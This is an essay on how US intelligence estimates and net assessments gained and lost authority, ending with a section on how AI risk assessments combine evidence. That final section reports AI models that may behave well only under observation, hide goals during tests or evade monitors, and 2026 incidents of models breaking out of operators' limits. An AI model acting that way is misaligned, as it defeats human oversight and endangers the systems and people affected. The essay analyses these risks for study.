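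Barry Watts, who worked for Marshall, told Skypek that the office's assessments of 1977 to 1979 strongly influenced senior defense officials. Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent findings from the assessments to the White House, where officials used them in Presidential Directive 59. The directive, which President Carter signed in July 1980, called for more limited options for nuclear strikes and explicitly targeted the Soviet political and military leadership.

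Soviet records support only part of the diagnosis. Soviet missiles did become more accurate, but Podvig found that American intelligence greatly overstated their accuracy. A net assessment that used the official figures would have repeated the error, because comparing both sides does not correct a wrong number for one of them. Even if the United States had lost as many ICBMs as estimators feared in 1981, it would still have had at least 200 of its roughly 1,000, plus its submarines and any bombers that escaped.

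The point about survival has held up better. Podvig's evidence that the Soviets spent heavily on surviving an attack fits Marshall's view that they had not accepted the American measure of deterrence. It does not show that threatening Soviet leaders personally would deter them better, which was a further judgment in the directive. Still, Marshall's diagnosis favored some remedies over others in practice, because he already believed that assured destruction was a deficient doctrine, and officials who accept that a doctrine is failing usually look for a new one.

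### Whether anyone can check a diagnosis

Analysts can check an estimate that the Soviets will have 200 missiles by a certain date against the number deployed, but a finding that the balance is "getting worse" is harder to test if it does not include a measure and a date. Skypek compares net assessment to medical diagnosis, but doctors see many patients with the same disease and can learn from tests and autopsies how often they were wrong, while Marshall's office had only one Soviet Union to study.

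This is partly a matter of how the office presented its work. One of Marshall's own four questions is whether a problem is getting better or worse, and answering it involves predicting the near future. In 1976 an assessor could have written down how accurate Soviet missiles would probably be by 1982 and how many American silos would survive an attack. These forecasts would have exposed the error about accuracy, though they would not have tested the whole diagnosis.

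The method is also hard to check. Skypek found no textbooks on net assessment, only a few articles and university courses by former practitioners, and he concluded that people learn it mostly through apprenticeship. Assessors choose their own questions and techniques, so two of them could study the same balance and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule. This freedom was deliberate, since Marshall thought progress depended mostly on "sustained hard intellectual effort". Outsiders therefore have to judge each assessment separately, and most have never been able to read one.

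Eliot Cohen, a political scientist who once worked for Marshall, wrote that many of the studies were highly classified and that some "went to only one or two consumers" (quoted in The New York Times, 2025). A secret study can help the official who reads it, and a Defense Secretary may get franker advice about American weaknesses if it stays secret. But researchers cannot count an office's failures if they see only the studies its former staff choose to mention.

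Much of what the public knows about the office comes from people who admired Marshall. Skypek consulted Marshall and Watts while writing his article and thanked both. The Heritage Foundation's *Obama defunding the Pentagon's net assessment brains* praises Marshall's "top-drawer analyses" and reports that people called his former staff graduates of "Saint Andrew's Prep". After the office closed, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, published a defense of it by Andrew Krepinevich, a former assistant to Marshall. These people knew the work far better than most critics, but they also had reasons to remember its successes. Still, Watts admitted that Marshall's influence was often indirect and "hard to nail down", and that the assessments had the least effect under Caspar Weinberger, Brown's successor.

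Defenders can reply that a good question is sometimes more useful than a forecast. Their strongest example is Krepinevich's 1992 assessment of whether precision weapons and information technology were starting a military revolution. He argued that new technology would not bring about a revolution without new ways of operating and new kinds of military organization. An official could use that idea without knowing which weapons would work or when. In 1994, as Marshall had recommended, the Pentagon set up a senior group to study the implications, chaired by the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

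Wohlstetter's team had also changed the question about bomber bases, but it then calculated and tested an answer. The 1994 group shows that Krepinevich's question interested senior officials, but not that it improved their decisions. Admirers also point to the office's 1977 assessment of Northeast Asia, which identified the region's growing importance to the United States. This looks farsighted now, but to judge how much skill it took, we would need to know which other regions and dangers the office singled out that later proved less important.

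### The 2025 closure and the office's present status

The office had survived earlier threats. In 2011 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed cutting its research budget by just over $1 million, but the cut did not go through. When the Pentagon later planned to put the office under the undersecretary for policy, members of Congress introduced a bill to keep it reporting directly to the Secretary, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Propose Bill to Prevent Pentagon from Moving Office of Net Assessment*.

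The office's most persistent critic in Congress was Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, who had been investigating its contracts since 2019. He focused on payments to Stefan Halper, a professor who had also been an FBI informant during the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2020 Grassley tried to cut the office's budget to $10 million a year. In a February 2025 letter (Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 2025), he also accused the office of improperly classifying taxpayer-funded work. Grassley asked the Pentagon for information about the net assessments the office had produced since 2007. The request was reasonable because the office also paid for many outside studies that were not net assessments, including a workshop report on Americans as a "warlike people".

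On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. He reassigned its civilian staff, sent its military staff back to their services and ended its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The office had just over a dozen staff, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. Hegseth wanted the office rebuilt around his own priorities and gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan. That evening, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman had confirmed the office would be rebuilt.

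In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form. But a Department of Defense (2026) list of senior posts, current to July, records that he abolished both the office and the position of director. It names no successor to James Baker, who followed Marshall in 2015, and the August edition still places net assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". Both accounts can be right, because the list covers only senior officials. The Pentagon appears to have a smaller net assessment office again, but without a director who serves as a principal adviser to the Secretary.

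## How these professions gained and lost authority

Sherman Kent wrote that intelligence officers given three wishes would ask to know everything, to be believed, and to have a good influence on policy. Because no one can know everything, estimators and systems analysts had to persuade officials to rely on judgments that might be wrong. They appealed to six main grounds, some of which can be evidence that a judgment is accurate, while others show only standing, meaning that officials have a reason to listen to the analyst.

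| Ground | Is it evidence of accuracy? |
|---|---|
| Access to secrets | Yes, if the secrets bear directly on the question |
| Independence from policy | Partly, because it removes one source of bias, but independent analysts can still be wrong |
| Agreement among agencies | Yes, if they reached the same answer separately, but not if they bargained over it |
| Quantitative method | Only if the inputs are sound and the criterion fits the decision |
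| Closeness to the decision-maker | No, though it helps analysts answer the right question |
| Track record | Yes, if someone scored all the judgments on comparable questions |

Secret satellite photographs made a great difference in 1961 by showing how few missile sites the Soviets had. In the forecasting tournament, however, traders with classified access did about as well as traders without it. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes.

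### Credibility or influence

Kent thought estimators should try to be credible and relevant rather than influential. He explained why in a 1960s essay, collected in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994). Interviews had shown that policymakers were grateful for facts from intelligence officers but much less interested in their estimates. Kent compared an estimate to a pyramid, with facts at the base and the answer at the top. Estimators usually knew more about the facts than their readers did, but any well-trained reader could reason from those facts to an answer equally well.

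Kent warned estimators against looking ahead to where an argument was leading and rebuilding it to reach a safer conclusion. Readers who caught them doing this would stop believing that estimate, and after two or three such cases would probably stop believing the office altogether. A policymaker might still overrule an honest estimate for domestic reasons, but Kent wanted him to feel "thoroughly uncomfortable" about it. Kent also thought estimates were most useful to people with no expertise on the subject, often including the president.

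Donald Steury, the CIA historian who edited Kent's essays, observed that an estimate's credibility depended more on the reputation of the institution behind it than on the quality of its analysis. Readers had little else to judge by, since nobody could prove a forecast when it was made. But a reputation for honesty shows only that the estimators believed what they wrote, as Kent's office did when it made its mistaken judgment about missiles in Cuba.

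Steury writes that the office's reputation for detachment impressed some people but also left it isolated in Washington, and the Nixon administration was openly hostile by the time the office closed in 1973. In a 1949 review described in *Kent Kendall Debate 1949*, the political scientist Willmoore Kendall had already argued that intelligence should directly help "politically responsible" leaders achieve their goals, largely by showing them which parts of a problem the United States could influence. In *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, Brown (2020) asks whether Kent's emphasis on academic objectivity has reduced the influence of intelligence.

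Kendall's approach would probably have produced more useful reports, because an analyst who knows what an official is deciding can address that decision. But an analyst who depends on one official's favor has a reason to please him and may lose his position when he leaves. McNamara's systems analysts and Marshall's net assessment office each owed much of their authority to the Defense Secretary they served.

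### The missile defense inquiry

Systems analysts drew their authority more from their method. That authority was publicly disputed in 1969, when the Nixon administration asked Congress to pay for Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptors to protect some of the Minuteman ICBMs from a Soviet first strike. Albert Wohlstetter, by then a professor at the University of Chicago, testified in favor. His opponents included George Rathjens, Jerome Wiesner and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. The administration won the critical Senate vote in August by 51 to 50.

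The most heated technical dispute was over what share of Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by up to 500 large Soviet SS-9 missiles. Wohlstetter calculated 5 percent and Rathjens 25 percent. In *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, Doty (1972) attributes the gap mainly to different assumptions about the number, power and accuracy of the warheads, the strength of the silos, and Soviet tactics. One disputed tactic was reprogramming, in which the Soviets would quickly aim reserve missiles at the targets of missiles that had failed.

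A rough calculation with some invented numbers shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose the Soviets fire 500 missiles, each carrying three warheads, at 1,000 silos, and a fifth of the missiles fail.

| Assumptions | Silos that survive |
|---|---|
| Reprogramming works, and each working warhead has a 95% chance of destroying its silo | About 4% |
| No reprogramming, 95% chance | About 15% |
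| No reprogramming, 80% chance | About 24% |

Reprogramming lets the Soviets cover every silo at least once with the 1,200 working warheads. Without it, they aim two warheads at half the silos and one at the rest, and no warhead reaches some silos because the missiles assigned to them fail.

Both sides based their figures on the mistaken assumption that each SS-9 carried several warheads that could hit separate targets. Each missile could attack only one target, even in the version that carried three warheads, so 500 missiles could have destroyed at most half of the 1,000 silos. Even Rathjens's figure was therefore far too pessimistic about an attack of that size.

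Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), a forerunner of INFORMS, to investigate his opponents' professional conduct. In September 1971 the society published its committee's report, which contained about ten pages of guidelines for analysts and a 63-page critique of the debate. The committee praised Wohlstetter's calculations and criticized Rathjens for errors and biased assumptions. It criticized six people in all. It also concluded that the administration seemed to have avoided the basic question of how easily the Soviets could counter the defense.

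Five of the 12 members of the society's council objected to the society taking on a "quasi-judicial function". Wohlstetter belonged to the society, but none of the six did, and Panofsky heard about the investigation only when he received the report. Doty, a Harvard biochemist who sympathized with Safeguard's opponents, complained that the society had judged people's conduct without first announcing any rules or limits. He feared that scientists would become less willing to advise the government.

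The society's vice president, Leslie Edie, defended the inquiry in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters. He pointed out that astronomers had publicly criticized Immanuel Velikovsky's theories about the solar system even though Velikovsky was not an astronomer. The journal's editor added that Rathjens had listed operations analysis as one of his specialties. Edie's comparison justifies publishing a critique of someone's calculations, but a finding of professional misconduct can damage a career and needs more safeguards. The physicist Richard Garwin would have accepted the same critique if individuals had published it under their own names.

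Another objection was that the committee had examined the wrong question. Douglas Brooks, an operations analyst, thought it had committed his profession's "cardinal sin" by choosing an inappropriate framework. Congress needed to know whether Safeguard would help preserve enough missiles, bombers and submarines to retaliate. The percentage of Minuteman missiles that would survive was the kind of lower-level criterion Hitch had warned about. Edie agreed that this percentage was not the goal of national defense, but said the committee had to limit its work somehow.

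The limit favored Wohlstetter's side. According to Doty, Safeguard's supporters had focused on whether the Minutemen were in danger, while its opponents focused on whether Safeguard could protect them. The committee mostly left out Garwin's argument that Safeguard would be useful only within a narrow range of Soviet missile numbers. If the Soviets had fewer missiles, they could not destroy enough Minutemen for the defense to matter, and if they had more, they could overwhelm it.

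The committee also seems to have applied uneven standards. It let Wohlstetter assume reprogramming, although he did not claim that either country could do it yet. But if anyone doubted that the Soviets could pin the Minutemen in their silos with nuclear explosions overhead, the committee required them to show that no reasonable tactic would work.

The inquiry persuaded few people who knew the subject well. Doty reports that, of those he knew, all but one of Safeguard's supporters approved of the report and all of Safeguard's opponents criticized it. Some experienced officials from other fields found the report's case against the six scientists convincing. These readers were the least able to judge the technical dispute, so the society's standing probably mattered most to them.

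### The agreed number of enemy troops in Vietnam

Two years before the Safeguard debate, the intelligence agencies also fought over a number, the size of enemy forces in South Vietnam. They were preparing SNIE 14.3-67, a special national estimate of the enemy's ability to keep fighting there. MACV, the American command in South Vietnam, put enemy strength at just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had concluded from captured documents that this figure was far too low, largely because it relied on old undercounts of guerrillas and part-time village militia. By mid-1967 the CIA was arguing for a total of up to about 500,000.

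MACV wanted to leave the militia out of the estimate of enemy strength. Its officers said they were mostly poorly armed villagers, including women, boys and old men, who could not take part in an offensive. CIA analysts replied that the militia planted many of the mines and booby traps that killed Americans. American troops also included dead militia members in the body count, so leaving the militia out of the estimate would make attrition look faster than it was.

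Enthoven's analysts estimated enemy losses in 1966 at about 1,730 a week, or 90,000 a year. Those losses would be 38 percent of a force of 235,000, but only 25 percent if the force also included 120,000 militia.

The disagreement about whether the militia were soldiers was honest, but MACV also had a political reason for its position. In August its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, cabled that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher total. George Carver, the CIA director's adviser on Vietnam, went to Saigon in September to negotiate. He found that MACV would not accept a total above about 300,000 and agreed to a compromise.

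The final estimate, approved in November, put the enemy's military strength at 223,000 to 248,000. It listed 75,000 to 85,000 political organizers separately and gave no current figure for the militia. A reader comparing the new military total with MACV's old count might have thought the enemy was shrinking, but much of the difference came from the change in categories.

The CIA's director, Richard Helms, did not have to accept this. The estimate was his, so he could have used the CIA's figures and let the military intelligence chiefs dissent in a footnote. The footnote would have shown policymakers that the agencies disagreed, largely about the militia, whereas the single range concealed the disagreement.

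After the Tet offensive of early 1968, the CIA reopened the dispute and again argued for a much higher estimate of enemy strength. The quarrel became public in 1982, when a CBS documentary accused General William Westmoreland, who had commanded MACV, of conspiring to hide the enemy's true strength. He sued for libel but dropped the case in 1985 before a verdict. There is better evidence that the estimators were pressured than of how far off their estimates were, because nobody has established a reliable count.

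### The National Intelligence Council since 2025

In the spring of 2025 the National Intelligence Council, the successor to Kent's office, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. This contradicted President Trump's justification for using a wartime law, the Alien Enemies Act, to deport alleged gang members without due process. According to *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, news reports about leaked emails indicated that the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had asked analysts to "rethink" their assessment. CSIS points out that officials can make such a request for legitimate reasons, such as new evidence, as well as political ones.

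In May, Gabbard fired the council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Nextgov's *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body* (2025) reports that her office presented the firings as a way to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

The dismissals gave other analysts a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions but are not evidence for or against the assessment. Banco and Landay cite two former officials and a current one who said that some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation, though the officials did not say on which subjects. A reader learns nothing from an analyst's agreement with the White House if the analyst would have agreed whatever the evidence showed. Readers usually can't tell which analysts would do this, so even honest work becomes harder to trust.

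The council also lost much of its capacity. The CIA, its main source of authors, stopped co-writing its assessments in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026) reports that about 20 of the council's staff had left or been removed by June 2026, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee and has long wanted a smaller director's office, denied any mass firings and called the return of career officers to their home agencies a step in the right direction.

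Five current and former officials told Banco and Landay that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. Two people familiar with the matter said production had slowed, while an official in the director's office said it remained close to "historic trendlines".

Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, has begun to reverse some of the cuts. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) relays an NBC News report that Clayton has asked some former staff to return. An intelligence official told Banco and Landay that the CIA has also resumed co-writing some assessments. But on November 23, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) reported that the CIA was still reluctant to lend staff to the council.

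### Why Betts thought failures were inevitable

Richard Betts, a political scientist who had worked for the Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable, even with good procedures and honest officials. In the best-known cases, he thought, the leaders who received the intelligence most often made the worst mistakes, analysts made them less often, and the people who collected the information seldom did. Evidence of a coming attack is usually ambiguous, and leaders interpret it through what they already believe.

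Betts also argued that most remedies have drawbacks. Assuming the worst produces false alarms, and officials learn to ignore a devil's advocate who routinely objects to everything. Merging agencies makes it easier to combine evidence but removes rival views.

An invented example shows the problem with false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 crises end in an attack. Cautious analysts warn of 3 of the 5 attacks and give 10 false alarms, so 23 percent of their warnings are correct. If they warned more readily, they might warn of all 5 attacks but give 40 false alarms. Only 11 percent of their warnings would then be correct, and an official who had heard so many false alarms might ignore the next real warning.

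Betts expected reforms to decay as the failure that prompted them receded. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), a book from National Intelligence University, provides some support, finding that the agencies introduced new ways of evaluating and challenging their analysis between 1972 and 1976, partly in response to mistrust after intelligence failures. Many of these disappeared, and the agencies had to rediscover them after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war. One was the use of devil's advocates, which the agencies had tried to establish after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Marchio helped write and apply the later standards, so he is not a neutral judge of their value, but the Iraq estimators did neglect such challenges to their analysis despite the earlier reforms.

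Betts's argument that some failures are bound to happen over many years does not excuse every failure. Analysts can still avoid particular ones, as the investigators of the Iraq estimate found when they examined the aluminum tubes. Agencies may also fail at different rates, but a single famous mistake or success is weak evidence of how reliable an agency is. A scored record on similar questions is much better evidence, although it may contain few or none of the rare disasters that matter most.

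Betts concluded that governments need some "tolerance for disaster". In practice, officials should avoid policies that work only if an estimate is correct, and protect against error when doing so doesn't require giving up too much. Steury credits the discovery of the missiles in Cuba to John McCone, who pressed for reconnaissance flights although his analysts thought missiles were unlikely to be there. The flights risked losing a plane and provoking a diplomatic crisis, but failing to detect the missiles could have been far worse, so the flights were worth ordering even if the analysts were probably right.

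## How AI risk assessments combine evidence now

Officials who follow Betts's advice to protect themselves against wrong estimates still have to decide which dangers to prepare for. Judging the danger of an AI catastrophe takes knowledge from several fields. Machine-learning researchers measure what AI systems can do and test how they behave. Security specialists judge whether thieves could copy a system, or whether the system could break out of the computers it runs on. Biologists know what a terrorist would need, besides a chatbot's advice, to make a biological weapon. Judging whether companies would delay a profitable product, or whether governments would make them, takes knowledge of institutions and politics.

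The answers also affect one another. A model capable enough to recognize a test may behave well only while researchers are watching, so the evidence about behavior can weaken as models become more capable. A developer's safeguards stop mattering once someone has stolen the model. Competition between companies can shorten testing, but a frightening accident might lead governments to slow them all down.

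Five main kinds of assessment try to combine such evidence:

| Kind of assessment | What goes in | How people merge it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert synthesis | Mostly published research | Writers settle on one text and describe disagreements | Findings in words |
| Government threat assessment | Secret and public sources | Analysts weigh them together | Judgments in words, sometimes on a probability scale |
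| Company risk report | Tests of a model and facts about safeguards | Staff write an argument, which outsiders may review | A risk level for that model |
| Quantitative risk model | Test scores, incident data and experts' estimates | Calculation or simulation | A probability or an expected loss |
| Survey or tournament | Many people's forecasts | Each person weighs the evidence privately, and organizers usually take the median | A median and a spread |

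### Assessments written in words

The broadest synthesis is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the more than 100 experts who contributed, and governments and international organizations nominated an advisory panel. Like an intelligence estimate, the report describes the evidence and does not recommend policies.

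The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts without saying how many hold each view. The first edition, published in 2025, said that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. By contrast, a dissenting footnote in a national intelligence estimate identifies the agency that disagrees and gives its reasons.

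Governments cover AI as one threat among many. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) presents the views of all the U.S. intelligence agencies in one document. It is not a substitute for a national estimate devoted to AI.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has written assessments devoted to AI, combining classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. In May 2025 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, and that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027. On the British probability scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent.

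That forecast had a date, so people can check it, though its wording makes this difficult. In several incidents disclosed in July and August 2026, AI models broke out of their operators' limits and acted against real systems. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, conclude that AI can now hack from start to finish on its own. Whether these incidents were "advanced attacks" depends on how that term is defined. Even if they were, one case is weak evidence that the centre was wrong, because an event with a 30 percent chance happens fairly often.

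Companies assess their own models in more detail. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. Its staff judged the risk very low but not negligible. They argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and probably could not carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed. They also examined the safeguards against particular kinds of sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion.

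A more capable model could weaken all of these arguments at once by hiding its goals during tests, planning better and evading the monitors, so the arguments are less independent than they look. Each company's report also covers only its own models, so no single report covers the risk from the whole industry.

### Splitting a scenario into steps

Quantitative risk modeling replaces the written argument with a chain of estimates. Engineers developed the approach for nuclear power and aerospace. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates.

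Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt this to AI, using cyberattacks as the main example. They choose a scenario and estimate how many groups carry out that kind of attack, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to get through every stage, and how much damage a successful attack does. They make these estimates first for attackers who use little or no AI and then for attackers with AI.

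Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $50 million in damage. The expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $100 million a year. If AI lets each group make ten attempts a year and raises the success rate to 6 percent, the expected damage rises to $600 million a year. The extra $500 million a year is the "uplift" from AI.

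Because historical data is scarce, Murray and colleagues get most of the numbers from experts, who compare their estimates and then revise them. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges and calculates the damage, which produces a distribution instead of a single figure. The researchers also ask experts how the estimates should change with an AI model's test scores, so that they can update the risk estimate from a new model's scores. Because few people know both AI and the relevant field, Murray and colleagues are also trying language models as estimators.

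They admit that scarce data on harm from AI makes the models hard to validate. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline risk. They also do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as labor market disruption. An old complaint about Pentagon analysis applies here too, that guesses look like measurements once they have been multiplied together.

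In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use broad probability bands, such as powers of ten, because they lack the data for precise estimates. They also explain that AI is harder to model than a power plant because an engineer can divide a plant into parts with known failure rates, while an AI model has no such parts and may fail in ways nobody listed. They compare the task to modeling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

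*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method. The lack of consensus matters in Europe because the code of practice for the EU's AI law calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining the term. The open questions include how to validate a model, how many scenarios are enough, and who should build and update the models. Murray and Wisakanto are among the paper's authors, so they are partly acknowledging open questions about their own methods.

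### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps gives the right overall probability only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Jackson and colleagues warn that simpler cyber-risk models often treat the steps as independent or nearly so. The invented example below shows how much this assumption can change the result.

Suppose a catastrophe requires four things: developers build a very capable system, the system has goals they did not intend, their monitoring misses this, and outside institutions fail to contain it. Suppose also that the industry is equally likely to be careful or rushed, and that rushing makes every step more likely.

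| Step | Careful industry | Rushed industry | Average | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable system | 30% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Unintended goals | 10% | 30% | 20% | 24% |
| Monitoring fails | 5% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Containment fails | 10% | 40% | 25% | 39% |
| **All four** | **0.015%** | **2.9%** | **0.5%** | **1.5%** |

If four specialists each supply the correct average for their own step, multiplying the averages gives 0.5 percent, but the true chance is about 1.5 percent. The product is too low because multiplying the averages treats the steps as unrelated. Each failure makes it more likely that the industry was rushed, and therefore that the next safeguard will fail too.

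Dependence can also lower the total. If the early failures were visible enough to frighten governments into acting, the chance that containment fails might drop from 39 to 10 percent. The total would then be about 0.4 percent, slightly less than if the steps were independent. Someone has to judge how governments would react just to estimate whether assuming independence makes the total too high or too low, and that judgment is outside most AI researchers' expertise.

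One solution is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which, with a probability for each factor under every combination of its causes. It can represent the rushed industry directly, and analysts can update it as test results arrive. But it needs many estimates. A yes-or-no step with three yes-or-no causes requires eight probabilities, and one with six requires 64. Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated probabilities.

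### Tournaments and surveys

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked people for the overall probability of each outcome instead of dividing the question into steps. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers make forecasts alone and then debate them in teams. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave about a 2 percent chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12 percent. For human extinction from AI, the medians were about 0.4 and 3 percent. The two groups' forecasts hardly moved closer together, despite months of debate and rewards for persuasive arguments.

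In 2025 the institute checked the short-range forecasts and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for AI experts. But the more accurate forecasters did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe, so the results could not settle the dispute about it.

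*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and again found that superforecasters had expected too little, while AI experts were somewhat more accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. However, Todd chose which forecasts to include, and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, so their errors were mainly about what AI can do.

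The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked panelists in May and June 2026 to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, as defined in the tournament, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. The table gives the experts' medians.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
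|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Conditional questions like these show how much a forecaster's worry depends on the speed of progress. Panelists generally agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before so many people died. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent.

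The wording of a survey question can change the answers a great deal. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A separate random group estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from a failure to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

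Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues surveyed people who might have to act on such estimates. They invited 350 people through professional networks, and 111 completed the survey between April and July 2026. Eighty-seven percent of respondents were current or former US government employees. The researchers acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people already interested in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work.

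The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. About a quarter gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. These figures are not comparable with the tournament's, which used a threshold of 10 percent of humanity, or more than 800 million people.

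Someone who gives loss of control a 33 percent chance and catastrophe 3 percent must think that losing control would have at most about a 9 percent chance of leading to such a catastrophe. Either the survey respondents expected most losses of control to be survivable, or they understood "outside human control" to include fairly minor incidents.

The survey's foreword reports that a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but that majority was 61 percent of only the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111. Nine of those 34 put the risk and their limit in the same range, so only about 25 clearly thought the risk was too high.

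Other surveys ask what should be done. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can share this policy preference while disagreeing widely about the probability of disaster.

### How far forecasters moved in late 2026

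The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach certain levels of ability. In August, its members Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they expected these levels only slightly sooner than before. One level is the "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

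Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. According to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and relayed a warning from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months.

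The main cause was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

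Forecasters who all revised their forecasts because of the same report do not independently confirm its conclusion, just as three refugees repeating one rumor do not confirm the rumor. Mowshowitz thought many of the forecasters were belatedly accepting what the companies had been saying for months. If so, the shift also reflects older evidence, but its timing still depended heavily on one organization's estimate.

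Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirmed METR's findings but thought forecasters were concluding too much from them. The findings are evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but they do not show that a system superhuman at such research would soon be superhuman at everything else. That might require data from the outside world that is slow to collect. He also thought that more computing power for experiments probably explained part of the acceleration.

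Earlier forecast dates for highly capable AI raise the estimated risk of catastrophe by making rapid progress more likely. To simplify, suppose the Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios are the only possibilities. A forecaster who accepts its experts' medians and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 60 percent should raise the chance of catastrophe by 2050 from 1.8 to 3.4 percent. Even if rapid progress were certain, the chance of catastrophe would be only 5 percent. Anyone who thinks the risk is much higher must therefore disagree with the median expert about what would happen after AI became that capable.

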